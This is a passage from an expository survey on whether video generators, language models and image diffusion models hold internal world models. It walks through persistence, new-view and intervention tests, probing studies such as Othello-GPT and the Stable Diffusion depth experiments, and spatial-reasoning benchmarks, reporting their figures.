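The three outputs are easy to tell apart, but systems often produce more than one. Marble produces Gaussian splats for viewing and collision meshes for a physics engine, so it is partly a renderer and partly a simulator. The meshes record where solid surfaces are, but the physics engine has to compute the motion. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 can generate video, predict the results of actions or choose actions, depending on the mode, so a single network fits all three categories. World Labs itself writes that the categories are not fundamentally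 separate and expects them to merge.

A system's outputs also reveal little about what happens inside it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* objects that the taxonomy classifies ways of decoding a representation without defining the representation itself. Knowing that a system outputs pixels isn't enough to establish World Labs's claim that a renderer "carries no explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure". A video generator is a renderer whether or not it tracks the unseen lamp. Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, adds that none of the classes covers whether a model can detect when its own predictions are unreliable, which is essential for controlling something like a power grid.

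### Tests that follow from the definition

If a system has good substitutes for f and g, its output should show it. For example, turning the camera changes only the camera's part of the state, so when the camera turns back, stationary objects should still be in place and events should have continued in the meantime. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, tested whether events continue while the camera is turned away. In one scene, a cat on the floor is about to jump onto the bed when the camera turns away, so the cat should be on the bed when the camera returns.

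They collected 9,600 videos from 23 generators, but only 2,073 could be scored on this point. In the others, the object never left the picture or didn't return in a recognisable form. The generators typically failed by showing the object as it was when the camera left, even though it should have changed while out of view. Changes that happened in place, such as folding something, caused more errors than changes of position. A persistence test also has to confirm that the camera moved. *MemoBench* (2026) found that some generators got inflated consistency scores by producing nearly motionless video.

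Persistence doesn't guarantee that views from new positions will agree with the old ones, because a system could replay a stored frame. Si, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *SceneMemBench*. They gave six models the same recorded video of a scene, then had each model turn the camera either to a view already in the video or to the same part of the scene from a new position. On average, the models did better with familiar views on all six measures, even in control cases where the camera had also moved through the scene. When models had to generate the whole walk themselves, the geometry score of even the top model, Google's Genie 3, fell from 0.820 out of 1 on familiar views to 0.520 on new ones.

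To test interventions, researchers start from the same state, change the action and compare the results. In *What-If World*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that for uses such as driving and robotics, whether the output changes with the input matters more than whether a single video looks right. The output also has to change correctly, which is hard to learn from watching alone. Suppose that in every training video of the flat, someone turns the lamp on after dark. A system could learn to associate lit lamps with dark windows, and then darken the window when someone turns the lamp on at noon. Ghosh describes the same problem in industrial data, where a model learns the existing controller's usual behaviour and mispredicts the effects of any action the controller wouldn't have taken.

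Unfamiliar cases help show whether a system has learned a rule or only stored examples. If it learned the rule from recordings with at most two presses of the switch, it should still predict that seven presses will turn a dark lamp on. *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* describes a controlled version of this test, using videos of objects that move and collide in a flat simulated world under exact mechanical laws. It tests generators on cases like the training examples, cases outside their range and new combinations. Unfamiliar cases also caused errors in Ha and Schmidhuber's fireball experiment. The controller learned to move in ways that took the generated game far from the recorded games, where the memory network's predictions were wrong.

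### Hard cases

The next table applies the tests to four things that people might or might not want to call world models.

| Case | Persistence | New views agree | Interventions | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table with every view of a room | Yes | Yes | Camera movements only | No |
| Physics engine with half the real gravity | Yes | Yes | Right kind of effect, wrong timing | Wrong in a consistent way |
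| Painter working from memory | Mostly | Roughly | Can often predict them | Often |
| Static scene file with a renderer | Yes | Yes | Camera movements only | New viewpoints only |

The lookup table would be enormous. With a camera position in each of the 50 million voxels of the room described earlier, and 360 × 180 = 64,800 directions at each position, it needs 3.24 trillion pictures, and it still has no entry for what happens when someone pushes a chair. Adding actions makes the table grow much faster. In the two-room flat, a table covering every sequence of 20 actions needs 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, entries, even though that world has only four states. It would pass every test of up to 20 actions but have no entries for longer sequences. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* would exclude such a table because it defines a world model as a compression of how the world changes, built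 with limited computing resources. Real networks are far too small to hold tables like these for everything they can depict, but they might store parts of one for common scenes.

The static scene file passes almost the same tests as the table of views, but it stores each chair only once. Moving a chair means changing one entry in the file, whereas in the table it would mean replacing every picture that shows the chair. Tests that use only pictures can't detect this difference, which is a good reason to intervene on a network's internal activations as well. The scene file has a state and the renderer supplies g, but f is defined only for camera movements, so together they are a complete model of a world in which only the camera moves. Connecting the file to a physics engine would extend f to the movement of objects.

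A physics engine with the wrong laws still has an f. If its gravity is half as strong as real gravity, a cup takes 0.57 seconds instead of 0.40 to fall from a table 0.8 m high. The engine correctly predicts that the cup will land on the floor, but not when. It seems fair to call this an inaccurate world model, since Craik expected every model to break down somewhere. An occasional physical error in a generated video therefore doesn't show that the generator has no model. Consistent errors could be evidence of a model with a wrong law, but errors that vary from one video to the next are harder to explain that way.

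A drawing can have geometric errors even when the person who made it has a model of the scene. Someone may know their childhood kitchen well enough to walk through it in the dark and still draw the table in faulty perspective because they lack drawing skill. A better test of what they know is to ask for a second drawing from the doorway, or to ask what the open door would hit. Flaws in generated pictures are likewise imperfect evidence about what a network represents, because the later steps that turn the representation into pixels can introduce errors.

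### Realism and internal models

The tide predictor shows that a world model doesn't need to produce realistic pictures. The game generated by Ha and Schmidhuber's memory network couldn't keep track of the number of monsters, but it was good enough to train a controller that beat the real game. Realism isn't sufficient either, because a film of the flat is realistic but pressing the switch has no effect on it. Motamed (2026), in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles*, tested video generators and also concluded that "visual realism does not imply physical understanding".

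Good output can still be some evidence of a world model. In tests of 23 generators by Lu and colleagues, those that depicted events correctly on screen also tended to get them right once the camera had returned, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.79. These correlations are far from zero, although Lu and colleagues stress how loose the link is.

*Are Video Generation Models World Simulators?* (2024), by the philosopher Raphaël Millière, distinguishes two senses in which a video generator could have an internal model. Millière wrote it after OpenAI presented its generator Sora as a step towards simulating the physical world. In the strong sense, a generator would simulate a scene by representing objects with physical properties and running their interactions forward in time, much as some cognitive scientists think people do. In the weaker sense, it would only need internal representations that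 preserve the structure of the depicted scene and causally affect the output. Millière doubted that Sora has a model in the strong sense but left open whether it has one in the weaker sense.

One reason for that doubt is that Sora removes noise from all parts of a clip together, so no step computes one moment from the moment before. This doesn't rule out a model of motion, though. A cup dropped from height h is at height h − ½gt² after t seconds. This formula gives the cup's height at any moment without computing the earlier ones, and a network could represent motion in a similar way. The objection also applies less to interactive generators such as Genie 3, which produce frames one after another in response to the user's actions.

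The weaker sense calls for evidence from inside the network, such as probes and interventions. A probe may establish only part of what this sense requires. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this with a simulated cart and pole whose true state was fully available. They added noise only to the predictions of what came next, and their probes still read the state perfectly while the predictions and the controller's performance got worse. For a video of the flat, a suitable intervention would change the activations from "lamp on" to "lamp off" while the camera is in the kitchen. If the network uses the stored state to predict, the bedroom should be dark when the camera gets there.

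## Whether language models represent the space they build in

A coding agent is harder to test for an internal model than a video generator, because it keeps its scene outside the network. Suppose an agent writes a bed's position to the scene file, then spends fifty steps on the wardrobe and the lighting and retains nothing about the bed. The position is still in the file, so the agent can read it again if needed, and the rendered views stay consistent however little the language model remembers.

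A good scene is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the room internally. Flaws are also hard to interpret. The people in the soybean field vanished from the side view because the file used flat cut-outs as a shortcut, but the network may still have correctly represented them as flat.

The model still has to produce the coordinates in the file. A y coordinate of 0.45 for the nightstand is right only in relation to the bed's position and width. If each new object requires an inference like this, a long list of coordinates that fit together would be hard to produce without some grasp of the space. But a model can also get fitting numbers by copying a common arrangement from its training text, or by trying a value, reading a collision report and trying again. It can also subtract half of one width from another as plain arithmetic, with nothing in the network that corresponds to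 a room.

### An experiment that would separate the two

An experiment could remove these aids one at a time. First, the agent builds an unusual room without renders, collision reports or a solver, so that neither feedback nor familiar patterns can supply the numbers. Then it has to predict a view that nobody has rendered. For example, a camera in the middle of the bedroom's east wall, at (4.0, 1.5), faces west. The centre of the bed is 3 m straight ahead. The nightstand is 3.75 m ahead and 1.05 m to the left, so by the projection equation it appears at

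x = f · (−1.05/3.75) = −0.28f,

to the left of the bed. For someone sitting against the headboard, it is on the right.

An informative test leaves the coordinates in the text but makes the model answer a question about a new viewpoint immediately, without written working or a program. If it answers correctly, the network must have made the change of viewpoint in its activations, where researchers could look for it with probes and interventions. Taking away only the file isn't enough, because the model processes its earlier text again at every step, and that text contains the coordinates. Deleting the text as well would leave nothing to test, since the network carries nothing else over.

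Some benchmarks already use parts of this approach. *SpaceAct* (2026) describes CubeBench, in which agents work on a Rubik's Cube they can only partly see. The benchmark gives agents solver tools so that researchers can tell whether they fail at tracking the cube's state, at spatial reasoning or at exploring.

*VoxelCodeBench* (Zheng and Bordes, 2026) came close to the first half of the experiment. A model receives documentation for 47 functions that place and combine voxel shapes, along with two or three short examples, and writes a program. It gets no picture of the result. People then judge from four viewpoints whether the shape is right. The source code of the underlying voxel software isn't public, so models are less likely to have learned it in training. GPT-5 produced the right shape in 87.9% of the 220 tasks. Random programs would score close to zero because they draw nothing recognisable.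 People didn't attempt the tasks, so there is no human score for comparison.

GPT-5 scored 97.5% on artistic requests, such as animals and everyday objects, but 66.7% on geometric constructions, such as arches and spirals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 89.5% and 52.8%, respectively. Many shapes can satisfy a request for a cat, so the models did best where the requirements were loosest. The scores also depend on skills that aren't spatial. When Zheng and Bordes added more examples to the prompt, Gemini Pro's score on the artistic tasks rose from 19.2% to 44.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 89.5% to 72.0%.

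Zheng and Bordes suggest that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have fundamentally different internal representations of 3D space. GPT-5 scored 84.2% on joining and subtracting shapes and Claude scored 42.1%, while both scored 54.5% on basic shapes with given dimensions. These percentages match 16 and 8 out of 19 tasks on the first test, and 6 out of 11 for each model on the second. These are too few tasks to support a claim about representations, and the tests didn't examine the networks' activations.

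*SceneActBench* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests the reverse of predicting a view. The agent is given a furnished room in Blender and one picture of it, and has to work out where the camera stood and which way it pointed. It can move a virtual camera, render and compare for up to 30 steps. Position and direction count equally, with the position score reaching zero at an error of 4 m and the direction score at 90 degrees. The best of 11 configurations, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, scored 34.5 out of 100. On average, its cameras were 4.8 m from the right place and pointed 54.5 degrees away from the right direction, compared with the 90 degrees expected from random directions.

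The agents made these errors even though they had the exact position of every piece of furniture and a working renderer, so memory can't explain them. They were poor at relating a picture to a room they could query. The agents used models from the first half of 2026, such as GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so newer ones may do better. The overall scores on the benchmark's five tasks, from 38.6 to 50.2, are harder to interpret. For example, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro came first overall and scored 59.6 on reproducing how containers open and close, although it moved only 13 of the containers' 391 movable parts.

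### A game board inside a network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games of Othello, each written as a list of moves such as F4. The model received no scene file, rules or picture of the board. Othello is played on an 8 by 8 board. On each move, a player must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change many tiles, and the legal moves depend on the arrangement of the discs.

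After training, its first choice of next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that open with C5. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each tile was empty, black or white. A probe with two layers was wrong on 1.7% of tiles at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Simple weighted sums of the activations were wrong on more than 20%. Because a two-layer probe can do part of the calculation itself, some doubt remained about whether the network represented the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed that doubt by showing that a weighted sum could read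 the board if it was trained to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white.

The interventions are the strongest part of the evidence. Li, Hopkins and colleagues picked one tile in a game, such as a white disc on E6, and adjusted the activations until the probe classified it as black. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers also receive information about the original board. They then compared the altered board's N legal moves with the network's N most likely moves and counted every missing or illegal one. The average was 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 for the predictions made before the intervention. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, it was 0.06 against 2.59. The network can't have learned its predictions for those boards from examples of them.

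Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They found that all seven learned the board layout, and with very similar features, so the result doesn't depend on one small network. Such a network may still work out the board with many narrow rules for particular patterns of moves, instead of one general rule for flipping discs. Changing the finished board in the activations doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

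Othello-GPT shows that predicting text can produce an internal state that the network uses, but it is weaker evidence that language models represent rooms. Othello has no camera and only 64 tiles, each with three possible contents, and every move in the training data was legal. Descriptions of rooms are much looser. A writer can mention "the lamp by the bed" without settling which side of the bed it is on. A coding agent also has less need to reconstruct the scene internally, because the scene is in its file.

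### Maps learned from words

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for spatial information in ordinary language models. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the Llama-2 models and trained linear probes, which compute weighted sums of the activations, to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average location. On places not used to train the probes, R² ranged from 0.88 for the smallest model to 0.91 for the largest. For places within New York City, the largest model reached only 0.36.

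A probe could do well on the world map even if the network stored only the country of each place, because the probe could learn where each country is from its training examples and put every place near the middle of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to a target's true location than the target's own predicted position was. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a learned map and describe such representations as ingredients of a world model that don't amount to a causal world model.

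Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, later criticised this evidence by running the same test on static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words appear near which others. Places in the same region tend to share words about language, culture and weather, and these vectors gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. The language models did considerably better, but mostly by putting places in the right country. Within countries, all the representations ordered places poorly. Static vectors for Wikipedia articles, which separate places that share a name, matched Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, but did worse than Llama-2 on coordinates.

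*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) also traces the maps to word statistics, but argues that models use their geometry in computations. It proves that these statistics produce map-like geometry in word vectors and finds that its predictions carry over to larger models. Both accounts could be right, since a map learned from word statistics may still be useful as a map. Barenholtz accepts that his comparison doesn't address experiments on cause and effect.

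The dispute has limited bearing on scene building. The position of Rome is a fixed fact that appears many times in the training text, so a probe for latitudes doesn't test whether an agent can keep track of where it put a nightstand a minute ago in an invented room.

### Predicting the next view

Behavioural tests come closer to this problem because they use new arrangements. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2025) introduces WM-ABench, a benchmark of more than 100,000 questions built from six simulators. In the prediction tasks, a model receives the current state and chooses the picture that shows the result of an action. The wrong pictures come from simulating a different action or a different starting state, so they often look very similar to the right one. For the human scores, three people answered each of 50 questions per task, and the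 majority answer counted.

| Task | Best of 11 models | People | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the top view of two objects from front and side views | 58.9% | 92% | 25% |
| Choose the view after one movement through a house | 70.9% | 98% | 25% |
| The same after several movements | 43.8% | 90% | 25% |
| Choose the result of a robot arm pushing an object | 33.5% | 100% | 25% |
| Choose the result of a robot arm dropping an object | 95.3% | 100% | 25% |

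The high score for dropping is less impressive than it looks, because Qwen2-VL, the model that achieved it, scored 59.2% on falling objects in another simulator. A general rule about falling should have worked well in both simulators.

Gao and colleagues later tested newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on 100 questions per task. On a driving task, GPT-4o had scored about 60%, these two scored 81% to 85%, and people scored 98%. None of the newer models exceeded 70% at choosing the top view. These models are also well behind current ones, so the scores are useful mainly as a record of which abilities improved first.

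The best-known recent figure comes from *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026), in which the best of 21 models answered 58.0% of questions correctly, compared with 87.2% for people and 25.9% for guessing, as Leiphone's *VLM 在预测性空间推理上的缺口还有多大？* reported in November 2026. The benchmark has 3,862 questions about 182 scanned indoor scenes. A model is given photographs of a room and a description of a change that no photograph shows, then answers a question about the result. For example, if the bed moves 1.5 m north, in which direction is one object from another? In 13 of the 16 types of task, the objects in the question are split between photographs, so the model has to combine several views into one layout.

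The top model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 67.1% on questions about unchanged rooms and 45.3% when a single object moved, turned or disappeared. When the whole room rotated, it scored 69.4%. Some of the rotation questions are easier than they sound, because a nightstand to the right of the bed, relative to the way the bed faces, is still to its right after the room turns. Moving one object is a better test, since the model has to update some relations and leave the others unchanged.

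Current systems can score higher than 58.0%. The 21 models tested included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, but not GPT-6 Astra or the other strongest models available at the time of the report. Training can also raise the score quickly. Li, Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which has only about four billion parameters, on similar questions about other rooms, and its score rose from 34.0% to 65.7%, above every model in the main test.

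That improvement barely carried over to other tests. On VSI-Bench, which covers the layout and dimensions of places shown in video, the small model rose from 40.7% to 45.3%. On MindCube, which tests whether a model can build up a layout from a few views and reason about movements in it, it fell from 31.2% to 30.8%. A different training method, which rewards correct answers, had nearly the opposite effect. The model trained that way scored 45.2% on MindCube but only 37.7% on SpaceCast-Bench. If training had produced a general model of space, the scores should have risen together. All these results come from one small model, so they don't show how well leading models do on VSI-Bench or MindCube.

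### What the coordinates add

In a further experiment with six of the models, Li, Su and colleagues added a written description of the original 3D layout to the photographs. The description didn't include the change, so the models still had to work out its effect. The proprietary models gained 30.7 percentage points on average and the general open models 10.9. Models specially trained on spatial tasks, which had scored close to chance in the main test, lost 3.3 points. Adding generated images or videos of the room after the change helped much less, partly because the generators often deformed or omitted objects.

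Much of the proprietary models' difficulty was therefore in extracting the layout from the photographs. Gao and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about collisions, sliding and falling. When they selected cases where the models had correctly answered the questions about the current state, accuracy on the next state changed by about four points or less. Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the difference in conclusions. Moving a bed 1.5 m north changes one coordinate by a known amount, whereas predicting a collision also requires physics. Correctly answering a few questions about a picture is also a much lower standard than having every position in metres.

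A coding agent that reads its own scene file has the same advantage as the models that received the layout as text. It can often reason correctly about a room when it has the coordinates, but may do much worse from pictures of the same room. This fits the earlier finding that agents build better from written descriptions than from photographs. It also supports part of the reply about spatial inference, because a model that can predict the effect of a movement from coordinates has a partial substitute for the transition function f, even if it keeps the state in a file. But the models in the SpaceCast-Bench tests could write out their reasoning before answering, so the gain of 30.7 points may come from written arithmetic. A test with the same coordinates but no written working would show how much of it the networks can do internally.

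## What image diffusion models represent about depth and shape

Anything an image generator represents about a room has to be in its activations while it makes the picture, because it has no separate scene file. The simplest representation would be a depth map of the visible surfaces. A full 3D scene would also include what the camera can't see and would determine how the picture changes when the camera moves. A persistent scene would also remain after the picture is finished, so that the next picture could show the same room. The evidence is much stronger for the depth map than for the other two.

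### Reading depth from Stable Diffusion

The best-known evidence comes from the 2023 study of Stable Diffusion by Chen and colleagues. They generated each picture in 15 denoising steps. At every step, the network passes the noisy latent through 16 self-attention layers, where each position in the image can draw on information from every other position. They trained a separate probe on the output of each layer at each step. Convolutional layers, which combine information from small neighbourhoods, gave weaker results. That makes sense, because judging depth usually requires looking at much of the picture.

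The probes were simple. One of the middle layers, for example, divides the image into 16 by 16 cells and describes each cell with 1,280 numbers. The probe estimates the depth of a cell as a weighted sum of those numbers,

depth = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₂₈₀a₁₂₈₀,

using the same weights for every cell. Software then enlarges the result to the size of the picture, 512 by 512 pixels. A second kind of probe classified each cell as foreground object or background.

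A generated image has no true depth to compare with, so Chen and colleagues took their labels from other networks. MiDaS estimates relative depth from a single image, and TRACER marks the object that stands out most. They generated 1,000 images and discarded those that were distorted, offensive, flat (such as comics) or without a clear foreground object. Of the remaining 617, they used 246 to train the probes and 371 to test them.

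Foreground accuracy is the overlap between the predicted region A and the labelled region B, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), which is 1 for a perfect match. The depth error is the root mean squared difference from the MiDaS map, in relative units, not metres.

| Source of the activations | Foreground overlap, step 5 | Foreground overlap, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
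| Denoising network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Image compressor | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Denoising network with random weights (best result) | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

The random network shows that the probes couldn't produce these results from arbitrary activations. The compressor, which converts between pixels and latents, is a control for the possibility that the latent itself already contains depth in an easily readable form. The latent contains some information about the foreground once the picture is finished, but little about depth at any step.

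Depth appears early in denoising. The probes could outline the foreground object at step 2 and the layout of a hotel room at step 5, when the picture still looked like noise. MiDaS failed on the same room until step 11. This comparison favours the probes, since MiDaS was trained on clean images and the denoising network on noisy ones. Estimating the noise in an image also amounts to estimating the clean image underneath, so at step 5 the network can already produce a rough estimate of the finished picture. The early depth signal could be part of that estimate, so it doesn't show that the network represents geometry before appearance.

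### Changing the depth inside the network

To test whether the network uses this information, Chen and colleagues intervened on it during generation:

1. They generated a picture and had MiDaS estimate its depth map.
2. They shifted the map by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, and filled the empty strips with the values at the edge.
3. They started again from the same prompt and noise. In the first three denoising steps, they paused the network at each self-attention layer and adjusted the activations until the probe's output approached the shifted map.
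4. They let the network finish the picture normally, had MiDaS estimate its depth and compared the result with the shifted map.

Five different shifts for each of the 371 test pictures gave 1,855 results. The median depth error relative to the shifted map was 0.63 for the adjusted pictures. For the original pictures it was 1.02, which is the error to expect if the adjustment had no effect. A similar experiment made adjustments in the first five steps to move the foreground object. The median overlap with the shifted outline was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original picture. The original's overlap is above zero because a large object partly overlaps its own shifted outline.

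The prompt, starting noise and network weights were all the same, so the altered activations must have caused the changes in the picture. Because these changes went in the direction the probe specified, the probe had found something that affects the layout. The remaining error of 0.63 was not much larger than the probes' error of about 0.5 on unaltered pictures. The experiment did not test an equally large change in an arbitrary direction, although such a change would be unlikely to move the contents of so many pictures in the requested way.

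The experiment provides less evidence about three-dimensional space. When a camera moves sideways, near objects shift farther in the image than distant ones. Chen and colleagues shifted everything by the same amount, which is more like sliding a flat picture across the frame. A network with a map of near and far regions could respond correctly without being able to compute a new viewpoint.

In another test, they copied an object's depth map to another place and made the copy more distant. A second object appeared there, and in some examples it was blurred or smaller, as a distant object should be. But the researchers had already shrunk the copy to match the perspective, so the network didn't have to infer the smaller size. They also edited these maps by hand and didn't score the results over the whole dataset.

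### Depth estimators made from image generators

If an image generator already represents depth, a little extra training should teach it to output a depth map. *Marigold* (Ke, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this with Stable Diffusion 2. The method treats the depth map as a grey picture and compresses it with the generator's own compressor. The network then learns to remove noise from depth maps as it did from pictures, with the clean photograph as an additional input.

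The extra training used about 74,000 computer-generated images, with exact depth for every pixel, and took about two and a half days on one consumer graphics card. On real photographs of rooms, the resulting model's depth estimates were off by an average of 5.5% of the true depth. The error was 9.8% for DPT, an older estimator trained on roughly 1.4 million images with depth labels.

Before computing these errors, the evaluation software multiplies each predicted map by one number and adds another, both chosen to fit the true depths as closely as possible. A map that puts everything twice as far away therefore gets the same score as one with the correct distances. The added number matters more for geometry, because moving every point farther away by the same amount changes the angles between the walls. Even an accurate map of this kind therefore does not fully specify the size and shape of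 the visible surfaces.

Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, obtained depth in metres from Google's Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that isn't necessarily a diffusion model. They mixed a small share of computer-vision examples into its original training data and called the result Vision Banana. It draws depth as a picture in which each colour stands for one distance, so software can convert the colours back to metres. On four datasets, an average of 92.9% of its depths were within a factor of 1.25 of the truth, slightly better than the 91.8% of Depth Anything 3, a specialised estimator. On nuScenes, a set of street scenes, it scored only 64.3%, well below the 84.0% of UniK3D, another specialised estimator. All its training examples for depth were synthetic. It received no information about the camera, so it has to infer scale from familiar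 objects and should misjudge distances in a realistic doll's house.

Gabeur and colleagues call this strong evidence that Nano Banana Pro already had the necessary representations and needed only a little tuning to reveal them. This is plausible because learning to estimate depth from scratch usually takes a lot of data. People also rated the tuned model's pictures about as highly as the original's, so the training didn't turn it into a completely different model.

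The evidence is indirect, however, because the extra training changes the network before anyone tests it. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (El Banani, Raj and colleagues, 2024) offers two possible explanations for good results after such training. The network may already have represented depth, or its weights may simply be a good starting point for learning many visual tasks. An experiment by Ke and colleagues suggests that their system learned a good deal from the added data. Its error on indoor photographs was 13.9% when they trained it only on synthetic street scenes and 5.7% when they trained it only on synthetic rooms. If the extra training had only taught the network to convert an existing representation of depth into a greyscale image, the choice of scenes should have mattered less.

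Accurate depth estimators can also be built from networks that weren't trained to generate images. Depth Anything V2 starts from DINOv2, which was trained to describe images without generating them, and had an error of 4.4% on the same indoor photographs. But it also used 62 million additional images with automatically generated depth labels, so the comparison doesn't show whether learning to generate images is a better starting point for estimating depth.

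*PrimeDepth* (2024) comes closer to a probe because it leaves Stable Diffusion's weights unchanged. It estimates depth from the activations of a single denoising step, with slightly better results than the original Marigold. The activations must therefore contain depth information, although extracting it may take considerable further processing.

Newer generators also make good starting points for depth estimators. *Iris-3B* (2026) trained versions of FLUX.2 Klein, a latent diffusion model, to estimate depth. Neither a version converted to work directly on pixels nor a separate pixel-based generator improved the results significantly. These estimators therefore don't seem to lose much information about depth when images are compressed into latents.

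### Beyond the visible surface

A depth map leaves out some relations in a scene, such as which table holds up a lamp. Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, tested seven properties of real photographs. For each yes-or-no question, they chose two regions of a photograph, averaged the network's activations over each, and gave the difference to a linear probe. They scored the probe by how often it would rank a random "yes" pair above a random "no" pair, where guessing gives 50%.

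| Question about two regions | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is one farther away than the other? | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| Are they on the same plane? | 96.3% | 94.5% | 92.3% |
| Is one the shadow of the other? | 95.4% | 95.8% | 94.9% |
| Does one support the other? | 92.1% | 92.8% | 90.6% |
| Are they on perpendicular planes? | 86.0% | 82.1% | 71.8% |
| Are they parts of one partly hidden object? | 84.8% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
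| Are they made of the same material? | 83.6% | 83.5% | 78.7% |

OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to match pictures with captions, scored 99.2% on the depth question, although El Banani and colleagues found that CLIP models produce blurry and inaccurate depth maps. The two studies used different versions of CLIP, but the results probably differ because comparing the average depth of two regions is easy. Things near the bottom of a photograph are usually closer, for instance. Stable Diffusion leads by 4 to 14 points on the question about perpendicular planes, which separates the networks better.

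The test on partly hidden objects comes closest to testing whether the network represents unseen space. A probe has to identify, for example, two visible pieces of a sofa as parts of the same object when something in front separates them. Stable Diffusion scored well above chance, but lower than on most of the other properties. Zhan and colleagues note that the network may represent this property poorly, or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

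A more direct test would be to predict the hidden surfaces themselves from a model's activations. *Zero-Shot Novel Depth Synthesis Using 3D Foundation Models Scene Representations* (2026) does this with layered depth maps, which store the distance along each line of sight to the first surface, then to each surface behind it. A probe on VGGT had an average relative error of 0.197, compared with 0.319 for always predicting the dataset's average map. VGGT was built to reconstruct 3D scenes from photographs, so this isn't evidence about image generators, but the same test would work on their activations.

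El Banani and colleagues created a benchmark, Probe3D, that tests another requirement of a full scene, agreement between views, separately from depth. For depth and surface direction, they trained the same kind of probe on each network, and Stable Diffusion came a close second to DINOv2. They tested agreement between views without any training. They took two photographs of the same object or room, matched each point in one to the point in the other with the most similar activations, and checked how many matches showed the same physical point.

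Stable Diffusion was among the best networks at matching points between two views when the camera had hardly moved, and among the worst when it had moved a long way. On chairs seen from different sides, it tended to match a leg with the wrong leg. It seemed to match parts by their type and place in the picture, such as "chair leg, on the right", rather than by identifying the particular leg. El Banani and colleagues conclude that networks like this one represent the visible surface but are not consistent in 3D.

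Their matching test may be too strict. Activations that describe a surface relative to the camera should change when the camera moves, even in a network that represents the space very well. Such a network could fail the test because it represents the viewpoint. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) also questions whether matching is a sufficient measure, because DINOv2 matched points well but did poorly when probes had to recover 3D structure.

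### What a probe can and can't show

MiDaS can estimate depth from a photograph's pixels, so an equally powerful probe could too. Good results from a strong probe may therefore reflect the probe's own calculations rather than depth information in the network. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by using probes that compute only weighted sums. El Banani and colleagues used a more powerful probe that combines several layers, because a network need not store depth in a form that a weighted sum can recover. Their comparison is still informative because the same kind of probe did well on Stable Diffusion and badly on CLIP, and that difference must come from the networks.

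Even a weak probe can succeed by using a simple cue, such as where objects appear in the image. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) tested whether eight networks, including Stable Diffusion 3 and PixArt-α, represent the direction from which the camera views a scene. The test scenes had a red ball and a blue ball on a chequered floor. As the camera moved around them, the software adjusted the camera's aim and zoom to keep the centres of the balls on the same two pixels. The balls' positions in the image therefore gave no information about the viewing direction, although their apparent sizes, shading and shadows still changed.

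Ding trained linear probes to estimate the direction and compared them with a small network that received only measurements of the balls and their shadows. Near the camera positions used in training, the small network was off by an average of 2.4 degrees and the probe on PixArt-α by 4.5 degrees, so the probe's accuracy at those positions is no evidence that PixArt-α represents anything beyond a few measurable cues. Farther from the training positions, the small network's error rose to 63 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing, while the probe on PixArt-α was off by only 6.5. The probe on Stable Diffusion 3 was off by 22 degrees, and those on the other six networks by 6 to 8.

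This is some of the best evidence that image generators represent more than the distance to each visible point, but it depends on very simple scenes. When Ding replaced the balls with scanned household objects, the errors for PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion 3 exceeded 90 degrees at the unfamiliar camera positions.

A successful probe also doesn't show how the network uses the information. In PixArt-α, Ding found that two directions in the space of activations carried most of the information about the viewpoint. Erasing them at one layer raised the probe error at the next layer from 7 to 37 degrees. Erasing six other directions that accounted for a similar share of the variation raised it only to 9 degrees, so the later layers depend on the two directions. But when Ding set the activations along those two directions to the values for a view turned by 90 or 180 degrees, the generated view turned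 by at most 7 degrees. The balls' material, their shadows and the texture of the floor changed instead.

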